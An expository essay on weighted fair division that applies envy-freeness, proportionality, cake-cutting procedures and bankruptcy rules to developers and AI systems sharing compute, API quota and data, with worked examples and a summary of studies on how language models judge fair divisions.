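# Weighted fair division and the sharing of compute, API quota and data among AI systems with unequal entitlements

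## Dividing resources among parties with unequal claims

Fair division is the study of how to share a resource among parties who want different things from it, in a way that each has reason to accept. Mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have worked on it since the 1940s, and most of their results assume that everyone has the same claim. Weighted fair division drops that assumption. A close relative usually has a stronger claim to an inheritance than a distant one, as does an investor who paid for most of a building compared with one who paid for a corner of it. Each party has a number, called its weight or entitlement, that represents the strength of its claim. Suksompong's review of the field, *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, traces the subject to two textbooks of the 1990s, but the idea already appears in the 1948 paper that founded fair division. In that paper,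 the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus remarked that his procedure for equal shares also works for unequal ones "under slight modifications" (quoted in Brandl and Mackenzie, 2025, *Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled*).

The same problem arises when AI developers, or AI systems that work for different owners, share machines, a model or data. Suppose three developers, P, Q and R, have weights 1, 2 and 4. They share a cluster of GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI models), a dataset, and the capacity of a large model, which they reach through an interface (API) that accepts a limited number of requests per minute. The weights might reflect what each developer paid, but for now it matters only that all three accept them.

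### Agents, weights and valuations

An agent is any party that receives a share, such as a developer, a team, a customer or an AI system. Each agent i has a positive weight wᵢ, and W is the sum of the weights. Only the ratios between weights matter, so weights of 1, 2 and 4, for which W = 7, express the same claims as 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. An allocation assigns each agent i a bundle Aᵢ. No two bundles overlap, and together they normally use up the whole resource, M.

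Some resources are divisible, meaning they can be split into any fractions. API capacity comes close, since a provider can set a quota at 1,000 or 1,001 tokens a minute (tokens are the short chunks of text that language models read and write). Other resources are indivisible and come in whole units, such as physical machines or exclusive licences to particular files. Whether a cluster is divisible depends on whether its operator shares out machine time or entire machines.

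Each agent also has a valuation vᵢ, which assigns a number to every bundle the agent might receive. Most of the theory assumes additive valuations, meaning that a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values. If R values one machine at 3 and another at 5, the pair is worth 8 to R. Additivity often fails in practice. A training run that needs eight linked machines gets nothing from seven of them, and the second of two near-identical data files adds little to the first. *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation* (Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues, 2019) defends the assumption as a compromise between expressiveness and simplicity, which seems right as long as one keeps such exceptions in mind.

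### From equal claims to weighted ones

With equal claims, two standards of fairness have dominated the field. An allocation among n agents is proportional if every agent thinks it got at least its even part of the whole:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for every agent i.

It is envy-free if no agent prefers another's bundle to its own:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of agents i and j.

A proportional division is not always envy-free. In *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Gasarch, 2026), Alice shares a cake with Bob and Carol. She values her own piece at 7/18 of the cake, Bob's at 1/18 and Carol's at 10/18. Her share is proportional because it is more than a third, but she would rather have Carol's piece. An envy-free division is always proportional when valuations are additive and nothing is left over. If my bundle is at least as good as each of the n bundles, it is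 at least as good as their average, which is one nth of the whole.

Both standards extend to unequal weights. Weighted proportionality (WPROP) replaces the even part by the weight's fraction of the whole:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ (wᵢ/W) · vᵢ(M) for every agent i.

Weighted envy-freeness (WEF) compares value per unit of weight:

vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ)/wⱼ for every pair of agents i and j.

For the three developers, WPROP means that R values its own bundle at least 4/7 as much as it values everything together. WEF means, among other things, that P values its bundle at least half as much as Q's, and that Q values its bundle at least twice as much as P's. Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate WEF with a building to which Alice contributed 3/5 of the cost and Bob and Charlie 1/5 each. Alice has grounds for envy if she values her use of the building at less than three times Bob's use or less than three times Charlie's.

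The averaging argument also works with weights. WEF requires vᵢ(Aⱼ) to be at most (wⱼ/wᵢ) · vᵢ(Aᵢ), and summing over all agents j gives vᵢ(M) ≤ (W/wᵢ) · vᵢ(Aᵢ), which is WPROP. The two standards are equivalent for two agents, but WEF is stricter for three or more. Suppose R values the whole resource at 70, its own bundle at 40, and the bundles of P and Q at 15 each. R gets the 4/7 it is entitled to, so the allocation satisfies WPROP for R. But R gets 10 per unit of weight, while P, with a weight of 1, gets a bundle that R values at 15, which violates WEF.

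R can have weighted envy toward P without wanting to swap bundles. It prefers its own 40 to P's 15, but objects that P received more relative to its weight. Weighted envy could also be defined by splitting bundles. If Q has twice P's weight, P would not envy Q as long as Q's bundle could be split into two parts, neither of which P prefers to its own bundle. Chakraborty and colleagues mention this version but keep the ratio of value to weight, partly because the ratio also makes sense for weights that are not whole numbers or fractions. The two versions agree for a divisible resource, because if P values Q's bundle at no more than twice its own, P could cut that bundle into two halves that are each no better than what P has. They can differ only when the bundle contains indivisible items.

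### Seventy node-hours

Suppose the cluster offers 70 node-hours next week, where a node-hour is one machine for one hour, and the hours are divisible and identical. WPROP guarantees P at least 10 hours, Q at least 20 and R at least 40. These add up to 70, so only one split is possible. WEF leads to the same split. Here, a party has weighted envy towards another if it gets fewer hours per unit of weight, so all three must get the same number of hours per unit. Dividing 70 hours by the total weight of seven gives each party 10 hours per unit.

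How much money an hour is worth to each developer doesn't matter, because both definitions compare each agent's values only with one another. Multiplying all of R's values by a thousand, for example, changes nothing. This means nobody has to decide whether R's research matters more than P's, but also that neither definition requires hours to go to the agent who would benefit most from them.

Suppose instead that 28 of the 70 hours are on newer chips and 42 on older ones. P's software runs only on the newer chips, R's only on the older ones, and Q's equally well on both. One safe division gives each agent a fraction of each kind equal to its share of the total weight. All three then agree that P's bundle is worth 1/7 of the whole, Q's 2/7 and R's 4/7, so WEF and WPROP hold whatever the agents prefer. A fair weighted division therefore always exists for any resource made up of a few uniform,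 divisible kinds, and finding one takes only arithmetic.

The trouble is that P now holds six hours it cannot use, and R holds sixteen. If they exchange hours with each other and with Q, they can do much better:

| Agent | Weight | Same fraction of each kind | Usable hours | After exchange | Usable hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 4 newer, 6 older | 4 | 10 newer | 10 |
| Q | 2 | 8 newer, 12 older | 20 | 18 newer, 2 older | 20 |
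| R | 4 | 16 newer, 24 older | 24 | 40 older | 40 |

P and R gain and Q loses nothing. An allocation is Pareto optimal when no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off, so the first allocation is not Pareto optimal. The second is, because all 70 hours are with a developer who can use them, and an extra usable hour for one developer has to come from another. The second allocation is also still WEF. Each developer gets 10 usable hours per unit of weight and could use no more than 10 hours per unit of the other developer's weight from anyone else's bundle. For instance, P could use the 18 newer hours in Q's bundle, which is 9 per unit of Q's weight.

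A Pareto optimal division can be unfair. Giving Q all 70 hours is Pareto optimal too, because any other division would give Q fewer hours.

### Why a divisible resource always has a fair weighted division

The hours in a real schedule usually differ in value. An hour just before a product launch is worth more than an hour on a Sunday night, and only the agent knows by how much. Theorists model such a resource as a cake, represented by a line from 0 to 1, along which each agent's value may vary. Valuations are additive, a single point is worth nothing, and one can cut a piece of any value up to that of the whole cake. A mediator who does not know the valuations can learn about them by asking an agent either what a stretch of cake is worth or where to cut to obtain a piece of a given value.

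A WPROP division always exists for whole-number weights, and so for fractional weights, which can be scaled up to whole numbers. To prove this, we replace each agent with as many clones as its weight, so P becomes one clone, Q two and R four. Each clone has its original agent's valuation, and all seven have equal claims. We divide the cake proportionally among the clones, so that each holds a piece worth at least 1/7 to it, and then give each agent its clones' pieces. By their own valuations, P gets at least 1/7 of the cake, Q at least 2/7 and R at least 4/7.

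The remaining step is to divide the cake proportionally among equals, for which Brandl and Mackenzie describe a simple method. Each clone marks the point at which the cake to the left is worth 1/7 to it. The clone with the leftmost mark takes everything up to that mark and leaves. The other six value that piece at 1/7 or less, so each thinks at least 6/7 remains for the six of them. They repeat the round on the rest of the cake until one clone is left with the last piece. The method takes 28 queries, with seven in the first round, six in the second and so on.

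Suppose the developers take turns on the entire cluster over 70 hours. Q and R value every hour equally. P's data arrive at hour 49, so P values only the last 21 hours, and any three of those are worth a seventh of the total to P. In the first round, the clones of Q and R all mark hour 10, and P's clone marks hour 52. If ties go to R, R's four clones take the first 40 hours in four rounds. One of Q's clones takes the next ten, because its mark at hour 50 comes before P's at hour 52. P's clone then marks hour 53 and Q's remaining clone marks hour 60, so P gets its three hours and Q's clone gets the final 17.

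R has 40 hours, Q has 27, and P has three, which are worth 1/7 of the cake to P. This division satisfies WPROP but not WEF, because R values its own bundle at 10 hours per unit of weight and Q's at 13.5. P's envy is even stronger, since Q holds 18 of the 21 hours that P values.

Dividing the seven pieces among the clones so that the division is envy-free, not merely proportional, solves this problem. R's four clones share R's valuation and none envies another, so R values their four pieces equally, at some amount a. R values each of the other three pieces at no more than a. R's own bundle is therefore worth 4a to R, Q's at most 2a and P's at most a, as WEF requires. The same reasoning applies to P and Q. An envy-free division exists for any number of equal claimants, and *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye, 2026) gives a procedure that finds one for n claimants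 using on the order of n³ queries.

Cloning fails if the ratio of the weights is irrational, such as 1 to √2, because no number of equal clones can represent it. A fair division still exists. *Cake-Cutting with Different Entitlements* (Segal-Halevi, 2018) relies on a theorem by Stromquist and Woodall that, for any fraction r, the cake contains a piece that every agent values at exactly r. P gets a piece that everyone values at P's fraction of the whole, Q gets a piece chosen from the remainder in the same way, and R gets the rest. All three agree on the value of each bundle, so the division is both WEF and WPROP. The theorem does not give a quick way to find the pieces, and Brandl and Mackenzie proved that with an irrational entitlement no procedure can guarantee even a WPROP division within a fixed number of queries.

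Segal-Halevi showed that WPROP among n agents sometimes needs 2n − 2 cuts, and Crew, Narayanan and Sprikl proved in *Disproportionate division* (2019) that 3n − 4 always suffice. *Using the KKM theorem* (2024) still listed the exact number as an open problem, so weights of 1, 2 and 4 might require four cuts or five. The procedure in Cseh and Fleiner's *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares* (2017) needs at most 2(n − 1)⌈log₂ W⌉ queries when the weights are whole numbers. For P, Q and R, that is 12 queries, compared with 28 by the simple cloning method. Cseh and Fleiner also proved that no procedure can do fundamentally better as the numbers grow.

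### What a rule has to get right

A cluster operator or an API provider needs more than a proof that a fair allocation exists. It needs a rule, meaning a method that takes in weights and valuations and returns an allocation. The rule will be used repeatedly, and agents may try to manipulate it. A rule for unequal claims should do six things.

- It should always have an outcome. Divisible resources pose no difficulty here, but whole units do. If P, Q and R share ten identical machines that nobody can split, their fractions come to about 1.4, 2.9 and 5.7 machines. WPROP would require at least 2, 3 and 6, which makes eleven. Hence the relaxed standards for whole units, which tolerate a shortfall of one item.

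- It should give larger claims their due. WEF and WPROP are two readings of what that means, and the 70-hour window shows how far apart they can be. WPROP is only a floor: it did not stop Q from collecting 13.5 hours per unit of weight while R collected 10.

- It should never punish a larger claim or a larger pool. Theorists call this monotonicity. Identical, divisible hours satisfy it without any effort. If the cluster grows from 70 hours to 77, the split becomes 11, 22 and 44, and if P's weight doubles while the cluster stays at 70 hours, P's part rises from 10 to 17.5. For less convenient resources one has to check.

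- It should resist lying and splitting. In the 70-hour window, P could have marked hour 59 in place of hour 53, still ahead of Q's mark at hour 60, and walked off with nine useful hours where honesty earned three. Most cake-cutting procedures promise something weaker than protection against this. Arndt, Im and colleagues (2026), in *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*, describe the usual standard, under which every agent that answers truthfully gets its fair piece, whatever the others say. A rule is strategyproof only if lying never pays. Splitting is a separate danger. When R divides itself into four accounts of weight 1, its total claim stays the same. But if the provider gives every new account a weight of 1, P can open a second one and move from 10 hours to 17.5.

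- It should waste little. Pareto optimality is the strict version of this test, and the split by equal fractions of each chip type shows that an allocation can satisfy both fairness standards and still leave 22 of 70 hours with developers who cannot use them.

- It should be computable and explainable. A guarantee that a procedure will finish is worth little if it finishes too late. As Gasarch recounts, the first envy-free procedure with any fixed limit on its queries dates from 2016, and the limit was a tower of six n's, each the exponent of the one below. Agents also have to be able to see why they got what they got. "Ten hours per unit of weight" passes easily. A customer who has lost out under a more elaborate rule may want to check the result, and will need something short enough to follow.

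## What gives a party a larger claim, and whether claims should be met in proportion

P, Q and R accepted weights of 1, 2 and 4, but a developer who dislikes its share will ask what justifies those numbers. The usual justification has three premises: some parties have stronger claims to a shared resource than others, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, and a number can capture that strength. If all three are true, fairness requires dividing the resource in proportion to the weights.

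The second premise comes from the philosopher John Broome, who defended it in his 1990 paper "Fairness". There are many reasons to give somebody a good, but Broome counted only duties owed to that person as claims. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, gives the example of a cook who needs an onion for dinner. Very few people owe the cook one, though perhaps a neighbour does if the cook has helped her in the past.

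### Where a larger claim comes from

Broome gave no full theory of where claims come from. He mentioned needs, property rights and debts of gratitude, and accepted that several influences can combine into one claim. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), which applies his account to decisions made with predictive models, lists desert, need and merit. For shared computing, the likely sources of a claim are what a party paid, what it contributed, how many people it represents, how much it needs and how important its work is.

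These grounds can point in different directions. Suppose P runs an assistant for a public health service with five million patients, while Q and R have a million users each. R put $4 million into the cluster, Q $2 million and P $1 million. Q supplied five million of the seven million records in the shared dataset, and P and R a million each. R owns other machines and is only 20 hours short this week, but P and Q are each 60 hours short. Dividing the 70 node-hours in proportion to each measure gives:

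| Ground | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Contribution of data | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| People represented | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Need | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Importance of the task | no agreed unit | no agreed unit | no agreed unit |

Each developer comes first on at least one ground. Averaging the four rows that have numbers gives P 25 hours, Q 27.5 and R 17.5, so R gets less than half of what it would get based on payment alone. Averaging isn't neutral, because it gives the four grounds equal weight. It may also count P's patients twice, since their number is probably why P is short of hours.

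Whether each of these grounds gives a party a claim depends on who is dividing what. If the three developers bought the cluster together, payment clearly counts, and P's shortage probably doesn't, because neither Q nor R owes P machine time. If a government bought the cluster to serve the public, need and the number of people served are much stronger grounds. Importance can be a strong reason to give P hours, since P's assistant may save lives, but any duty here is owed to the patients. On Broome's account, a benefit like that can outweigh fairness without strengthening P's own claim. An operator that puts P first during an epidemic could therefore keep the weights unchanged and say openly that it is departing from them for a good reason.

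The third premise holds better for some claims in the table than for others. Dollars and people can be counted, so "four times as strong" has a plain meaning. Records can be counted too, but they differ in quality, and valuing contributed data is a separate problem. Need is harder to measure. P's 60 missing hours are three times R's 20, but P might be able to postpone its work and R might not.

Even when a claim can be measured, its size depends on what it is a claim to. Piller gives the example of scarce medical treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger claim than the old, but if they only have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference. Similarly, a developer with an enormous training run has a larger claim if developers are owed the completion of their projects, but not if they are owed access to machines.

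### Whose claim it is

An AI system that requests compute for a customer usually has no claim of its own. It presents the claim of the customer, or of the developer that serves the customer. A user who starts ten assistants should therefore not get ten times the weight. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a study of markets in which AI systems trade with one another, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) accordingly propose giving a starting allowance to each user rather than each system. They also expect systems that operate independently of any individual to outnumber personal assistants. The claims of such systems would presumably belong to the organisations that run them.

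An AI system can hold a claim itself only if somebody owes it something. Contribution is one possible basis. Tomašev and colleagues describe a scheme in which one system answers a user with help from a second, which relied on a third, and credit for the answer passes back along the chain. If the operator collects the credit, however, the scheme rewards the operator rather than the system. Need is a possible basis only if the system has interests that a lack of compute can harm, which nobody has established. The definitions of WEF and WPROP work the same whether the claimant is the system or its operator, so whoever sets the weights has to decide which of them the weights belong to.

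### Why proportion

Suppose the first and third premises hold and R's claim is four times as strong as P's. Why should R get four times as much rather than everything? Broome argues that if two people with equal claims to an indivisible good should have equal chances of getting it, it would be odd for one of them to lose every chance because their claim was slightly weaker. He therefore proposed a lottery for such goods, weighted by the strength of each claim. For divisible goods, the corresponding answer is proportional shares.

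This argument shows that a stronger claim should not simply override a weaker one, but it doesn't show that claims should be met in proportion to their strength. Dividing the 70 hours in proportion to the square roots of the weights would also give more to stronger claims and something to everyone, with P getting about 15.9 hours, Q 22.4 and R 31.7.

A better argument for proportion uses the same idea as the clones in cake cutting. R's $4 million is the same as four payments of $1 million. If equal payments deserve equal treatment, each million should bring the same number of hours, so R should get four times what P gets. The argument works equally well for claims based on the number of people a party represents. It fails for need, because one severe need is not made up of several mild ones. Proportion is therefore most convincing for claims based on things that can be counted.

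If fairness requires only that claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength, the operator can fairly give P one hour, Q two and R four, and leave the other 63 idle. Broome accepted this, and thought that giving everyone nothing is perfectly fair when their claims are equal. Piller defends him by pointing out that Broome also thought claims ought to be satisfied, but as a moral requirement separate from fairness. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, argue that satisfying claims is part of fairness. If three developers jointly built a cluster, they are owed all of it as a group, so an operator that leaves 63 hours idle treats the group unfairly, even if it treats the members fairly relative to one another. On either view, the operator is wrong to leave the hours idle.

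### Relative weights and fixed amounts

Wintein and Heilmann distinguish the strength of a claim from its amount. In one of their examples, a debtor owes 20 to one creditor and 60 to another but has only 40. The claims are equally strong but differ in amount, so each creditor should get half of what he is owed, which is 10 for the first and 30 for the second. In another example, two partners spent one day and three days a week on a project that is now worth 20. Both claim part of the same 20, but the second partner's claim is three times as strong, so they should get 5 and 15.

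The creditor who gets 10 is still owed 10 more, but the partner who gets 5 has received everything due to her. Wintein and Heilmann call the creditor's claim absolute and the partner's notional. A customer who reserved 100 machines is like the creditor, and a developer who co-owns a cluster is like the partner.

One formula covers both. If there are E units to divide, and agent i has a claim of amount aᵢ and strength sᵢ, then agent i gets

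sᵢaᵢ / (s₁a₁ + … + sₙaₙ) × E.

Each co-owner has a claim to the entire cluster, so only the strengths of their claims affect the division, which gives them 10, 20 and 40 of the 70 hours. Customers with reservations have equally strong claims, so only the amounts matter. If the operator promised them 10, 20 and 40 hours, they get the same shares as the co-owners. But if the available time doubles to 140 hours, the co-owners' shares double too, while the customers are still due only what the operator promised.

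The formula can go wrong when claims differ in both strength and amount. In another of Wintein and Heilmann's examples, adapted here from money to machines, an operator has promised 20 nodes to P, 60 to Q and 40 to R, but only 80 work. P's claim is twice as strong as each of the others because its need is greater. The formula gives P 22.9 nodes, Q 34.3 and R 22.9, so P gets more than it was promised while Q and R get less. Wintein and Heilmann's remedy, the absolute priority rule, gives P its 20 nodes first and then applies the formula to Q and R, who get 36 and 24.

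A simpler case counts against proportion itself. Suppose the operator has promised 20 nodes to P and 60 to Q, all 80 are working, and P's claim is again twice as strong. If the operator met the claims in proportion to their strength, P would get all 20 of its nodes and Q would get only 30 of its 60, leaving 30 unused. The operator should clearly keep both promises. When claims are for limited amounts, the second premise needs an exception for any claim that the operator can meet in full.

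### When an operator has promised too much

Even among equally strong claims, proportion has a serious rival. Suppose an operator has promised 100 nodes to P, 200 to Q and 300 to R, and a power failure leaves it with far fewer than 600. The Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary, discusses three creditors with exactly these claims on a dead man's estate. It gives divisions for estates of 100, 200 and 300:

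| Nodes available | Talmudic division (P, Q, R) | Proportional division (P, Q, R) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 16.7, 33.3, 50 |
| 200 | 50, 75, 75 | 33.3, 66.7, 100 |
| 300 | 50, 100, 150 | 50, 100, 150 |
| 400 | 50, 125, 225 | 66.7, 133.3, 200 |

The first row looks like equal division and the third like proportion, but the second fits neither. Commentators struggled with these figures for almost two thousand years. The game theorist Barry O'Neill studied a related inheritance problem in 1982, and Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud*, found a single rule behind all three divisions. The fourth row follows from that rule.

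In *Game Theory in the Talmud*, Aumann (2002) explains it without game theory. Elsewhere in the Talmud, two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person concedes half the garment, so only the other half is in dispute, and they split that equally. The first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. With more than two claimants, any two of them must divide what they jointly receive in this way.

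In the row for 200 nodes, P and Q together hold 125. P claims only 100, so it concedes 25 to Q. Both claim the remaining 100, and an equal split leaves P with 50 and Q with 75. Q and R together hold 150, which each claims in full, so they get 75 each. Aumann shows that for any set of claims and any number of claimants, exactly one division passes this test for every pair.

The shares can also be calculated directly. If the supply is at most half of the total claims, everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than half its claim. If the supply is larger, everyone loses the same amount, except that nobody loses more than half its claim. With 400 nodes the operator is 200 short, so P loses 50, and Q and R lose 75 each. The rule therefore favours small claims when the shortage is severe and large ones when it is mild.

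Proportional division treats every dollar of debt alike, and Aumann remarks that this means looking at dollars rather than people. He thinks equal division makes good sense when the estate is no larger than the smallest debt, because one might well ignore any part of a claim that exceeds the whole estate. For example, with 100 nodes available, P, Q and R each have a claim to all of them.

I don't expect one of these rules to be best for every cluster, because each can be manipulated in a different way. If 100 nodes are available and R divides its contract among three subsidiaries with claims of 100 each, the Talmudic rule gives each of the five claimants 20 nodes, so R's group gets 60 where R alone got 33.3. Under proportion it gets 50 either way. But if R can state its own claim and raises it from 300 to 3,000, proportion gives it about 91 nodes, while the Talmudic rule still gives it 33.3.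 Proportion therefore suits an operator that has signed contracts but cannot tell who is behind each account, while the Talmudic rule suits one that knows its customers but has to take their word for what they are owed.

### Equal budgets

One alternative rejects unequal starting claims. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined people dividing resources at an auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend. The outcome passes his envy test if it is envy-free in the ordinary, unweighted sense. Tomašev and colleagues propose an auction of this kind for AI systems that act for users. Each user gets the same amount of a virtual currency, which their system uses to bid for computing power, proprietary datasets or priority in a queue. In this version of the envy test, unspent currency counts as part of each bundle.

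The proposal accepts that users with different aims end up with different bundles, but it tries to remove the advantage of starting with more. In the earlier example, P and Q can use the 28 hours on newer chips, and Q and R can use the 42 on older ones. With equal budgets, all hours sell at the same price and each developer buys 23⅓ usable hours. With budgets of 1, 2 and 4, the same auction would give them 10, 20 and 40 hours, the division they reached earlier by exchanging hours. (Markets with unequal budgets are closely related to maximum weighted Nash welfare.) Dworkin's view and a weighted rule thus differ on what each party should start with, and an auction can implement either.

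The effect of equal budgets also depends on whether they go to developers or to users. If the three developers get equal budgets, they have equal weights. If each user gets an equal budget, which is closer to what Tomašev and colleagues have in mind, P has five times the budget of Q or R, because it has five million of the seven million users. The developers' weights are then unequal, but only because they represent different numbers of people.

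Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. A more capable system may bid more cleverly or do more with the same resources, so equal budgets may not give everyone an equal start. People who have no such system, or don't want one to act for them, are left out unless some other arrangement covers them. I think equal budgets also fit a public resource much better than a jointly bought one. If R paid for four sevenths of a cluster, an auction that gives R the same budget as everyone else takes something from R, and R might not pay for the next cluster.

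### Weights and power

The case for equal budgets rests partly on a suspicion that weights make existing power look fair. R has four times P's weight because it had four times P's money, and the resulting division is called "envy-free". WEF and WPROP cannot resolve this suspicion, because they take the weights as given when testing an allocation. If R had forced the others to accept weights of 1, 2 and 67, giving R 67 of the 70 hours would satisfy both criteria.

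The best reply is that R would use its power anyway, and a stated weight at least gives P something to dispute. P can ask which ground justifies the 67, and can show what it would receive if the weights reflected users or need. In a private deal, P might never learn how R got its hours. But a stated weight helps only if P can see it and somebody who can change it has to listen. Confidential contracts hide the weights, and a provider with no serious competitor has little reason to commit to hearing objections.

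### What language models treat as fair

Language models increasingly advise on divisions or negotiate for one of the parties, so their judgments of fairness may affect who gets what. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, with people who had answered a questionnaire in 2007. They asked the models for the fairest division in ten small problems, 100 times per problem.

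In one problem, three people divide three items and five units of money. The first person values the items at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. If the first person gets the first item, the second gets the second item and the money, and the third gets the third item, all three end up with 45. But the third person envies the first, whose item she values at 50. Giving the third person the money instead removes the envy and makes the payoffs 45, 40 and 50.

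People proposed equal payoffs in 55.1% of answers and the envy-free division in 12.7%. GPT-4o proposed equal payoffs in 8% of its answers, Gemini did in 2%, and the other two models never did. In a problem without money, 32.6% of people chose the only division with equal payoffs. GPT-4o chose it in one answer out of 100, and the other models never did.

Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of finding such a division. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of finished divisions, GPT-4o chose equal payoffs more than 60% of the time in each of the five problems they tested. Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of the five, while Gemini and Llama still hardly ever did.

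In *Fair Like Us?* (September 2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues put models in the position of a recipient. They took answers from 150 people, each of whom had judged ten divisions of ten items among four recipients, and gave seven models the same questions. The questions included whether the participant's own share was acceptable and whether the participant wanted to swap bundles with somebody. The models matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time. Newer and larger models did no better. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent, reached 61%, while the much smaller Phi-4 had the top score.

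The models were also less likely to accept the shares they were offered. In one comparison, Han and colleagues showed participants everyone's bundles and offered them shares that met ordinary proportionality or a looser standard. People accepted 86% of these shares, while GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 19%. When a swap could benefit both sides, people made it less than half the time and every model made it more than 80% of the time. Many people also made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

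Neither study tested unequal claims, and Han and colleagues note that their fairness standards leave out need, merit and prior disadvantage. It is therefore unknown whether a model would respect weights of 1, 2 and 4, but one of their findings gives a reason to check. In the written reasoning of three models, they found that a model that saw only its own bundle mostly checked whether it had received an equal fraction of the total value. For three developers sharing 70 hours, that fraction is 23⅓ hours. A model applying this test for P would reject the 10 hours P is due, and one applying it for R would accept 24 hours when R is due 40. Han and colleagues recommend asking a model to report the criterion it used, which a developer with an unequal claim would want to know before accepting a deal.

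## Weighted envy-freeness when resources come in whole units

An operator that cannot split its machines can rarely give everyone an exact share. The weights of P, Q and R add up to seven, so identical machines can be divided exactly only when their number is a multiple of seven. With ten machines, at least one of the three will have weighted envy. Theorists therefore ask how much weighted envy to tolerate, and unequal weights allow more than one reasonable answer.

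### Why swapping bundles stops working

With equal weights, the envy-cycle method, which Lipton and colleagues published in 2004, keeps envy small. It hands out items one at a time, always to an agent whom nobody envies. If there is no such agent, some agents must form a cycle in which each envies the next, and each of them takes the next one's bundle. Everyone in the cycle gains, and repeating this eventually leaves an agent whom nobody envies. Any envy that remains at the end would disappear if the last item added to the envied bundle were removed.

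The method relies on envious agents wanting to swap. But an agent can have weighted envy and still prefer its own bundle, as R did when it envied P.

Chakraborty and colleagues give a case in which a swap leaves one party much worse off. Twelve machines are to be divided between P and Q, whose weights are 1 and 2. The first machine is worth 1 to P and 1.1 to Q, the next ten are worth 0.21 each to P and 0.2 each to Q, and the last is worth 0.1 to both. If P gets the first machine, Q has weighted envy and still has it after receiving all of the next ten. Per unit of weight, Q then values its own machines at 1 and P's at 1.1, while P values its own at 1 and Q's at 1.05. Each envies the other, so the method swaps their bundles. P's value rises from 1 to 2.1, but Q's falls from 2 to 1.1. Q now has 0.55 per unit of weight, while P's new bundle would be worth 1.8 to Q even without one of its machines,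 a gap too large for the last machine to close.

The method still works when all agents have the same valuation, because weighted envy then cannot form a cycle. Around such a cycle, value per unit of weight would have to rise at every step and still end where it started.

### Tolerating one item

Weighted envy-freeness up to one item (WEF1) allows agent i to have weighted envy toward agent j, as long as removing a single item g from j's bundle would end it:

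vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g)/wⱼ for some item g in Aⱼ.

The condition applies to every pair of agents, and each pair can have a different item g. With additive valuations, a WEF1 allocation always exists, and a picking sequence, in which agents take turns choosing their favourite remaining item, produces one. Under equal weights, the agents can repeat a fixed order. Under unequal weights, Chakraborty and colleagues give each turn to the agent with the smallest ratio tᵢ/wᵢ, where tᵢ is the number of picks agent i has already made.

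For P, Q and R, with ties going to the earlier letter, the first ten turns are:

| Turn | P's ratio | Q's ratio | R's ratio | Who picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | P |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Q |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | R |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | R |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Q |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | R |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | R |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | P |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Q |
| 10 | 2 | 3/2 | 1 | R |

After seven turns all three ratios are equal, and the order starts again. Ten machines are therefore split 2, 3 and 5, compared with exact shares of about 1.4, 2.9 and 5.7.

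The order of turns depends only on the weights, so an operator can publish it before anyone states a preference. Chakraborty and colleagues use buckets of water to explain why this order produces WEF1 even when the machines differ and the agents disagree about their value. For any two agents i and j, we put down a bucket containing one unit of water each time i picks. Each time j picks, except the first, we put down an empty bucket with room for wᵢ/wⱼ units. We may pour water from any of i's buckets into any of j's buckets that came later. If we can fill all of j's buckets, i's envy toward j is within one item.

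This works because every item that j picked later was still available when i picked. Agent i therefore values its item at least as much as any of those later ones, so water always flows from one item to another that i values no more. If j's buckets are all full, i values its own bundle at least wᵢ/wⱼ times as much as j's bundle without j's first item. Dividing both sides of this inequality by wᵢ gives WEF1.

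There is always enough water to fill j's buckets. When j has already picked r times and gets another turn, its ratio r/wⱼ is at most i's ratio tᵢ/wᵢ. So i has picked at least r · wᵢ/wⱼ times, and r · wᵢ/wⱼ is the total capacity of j's buckets, including the new one.

In the table, P makes its second pick at turn 8. To check R's envy toward P, we place an empty four-unit bucket at that turn. R has made exactly four picks by then, enough to fill it. To check P's envy toward R, we use buckets that each hold a quarter of a unit. P's single unit from turn 1 fills R's buckets at turns 4, 6 and 7, with a quarter of a unit left over.

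Picking sequences can waste value. Suppose two developers with equal weights share two machines. The first values both at 0.5, and the second values them at 0.8 and 0.2. If the first developer picks first, it may take the machine that the second values at 0.8, even though it values the other machine equally. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that an allocation satisfying both WEF1 and Pareto optimality always exists, but finding one takes a more complicated, market-based procedure.

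For two agents, a quick method sorts the items by the ratio of the first agent's value to the second's, from highest to lowest. The first agent takes items from the front until its weighted envy is within one item, and the second gets the rest. In the example, the machine worth 0.5 to the first developer and 0.2 to the second comes first, so the first developer takes it and the second gets the machine it wanted.

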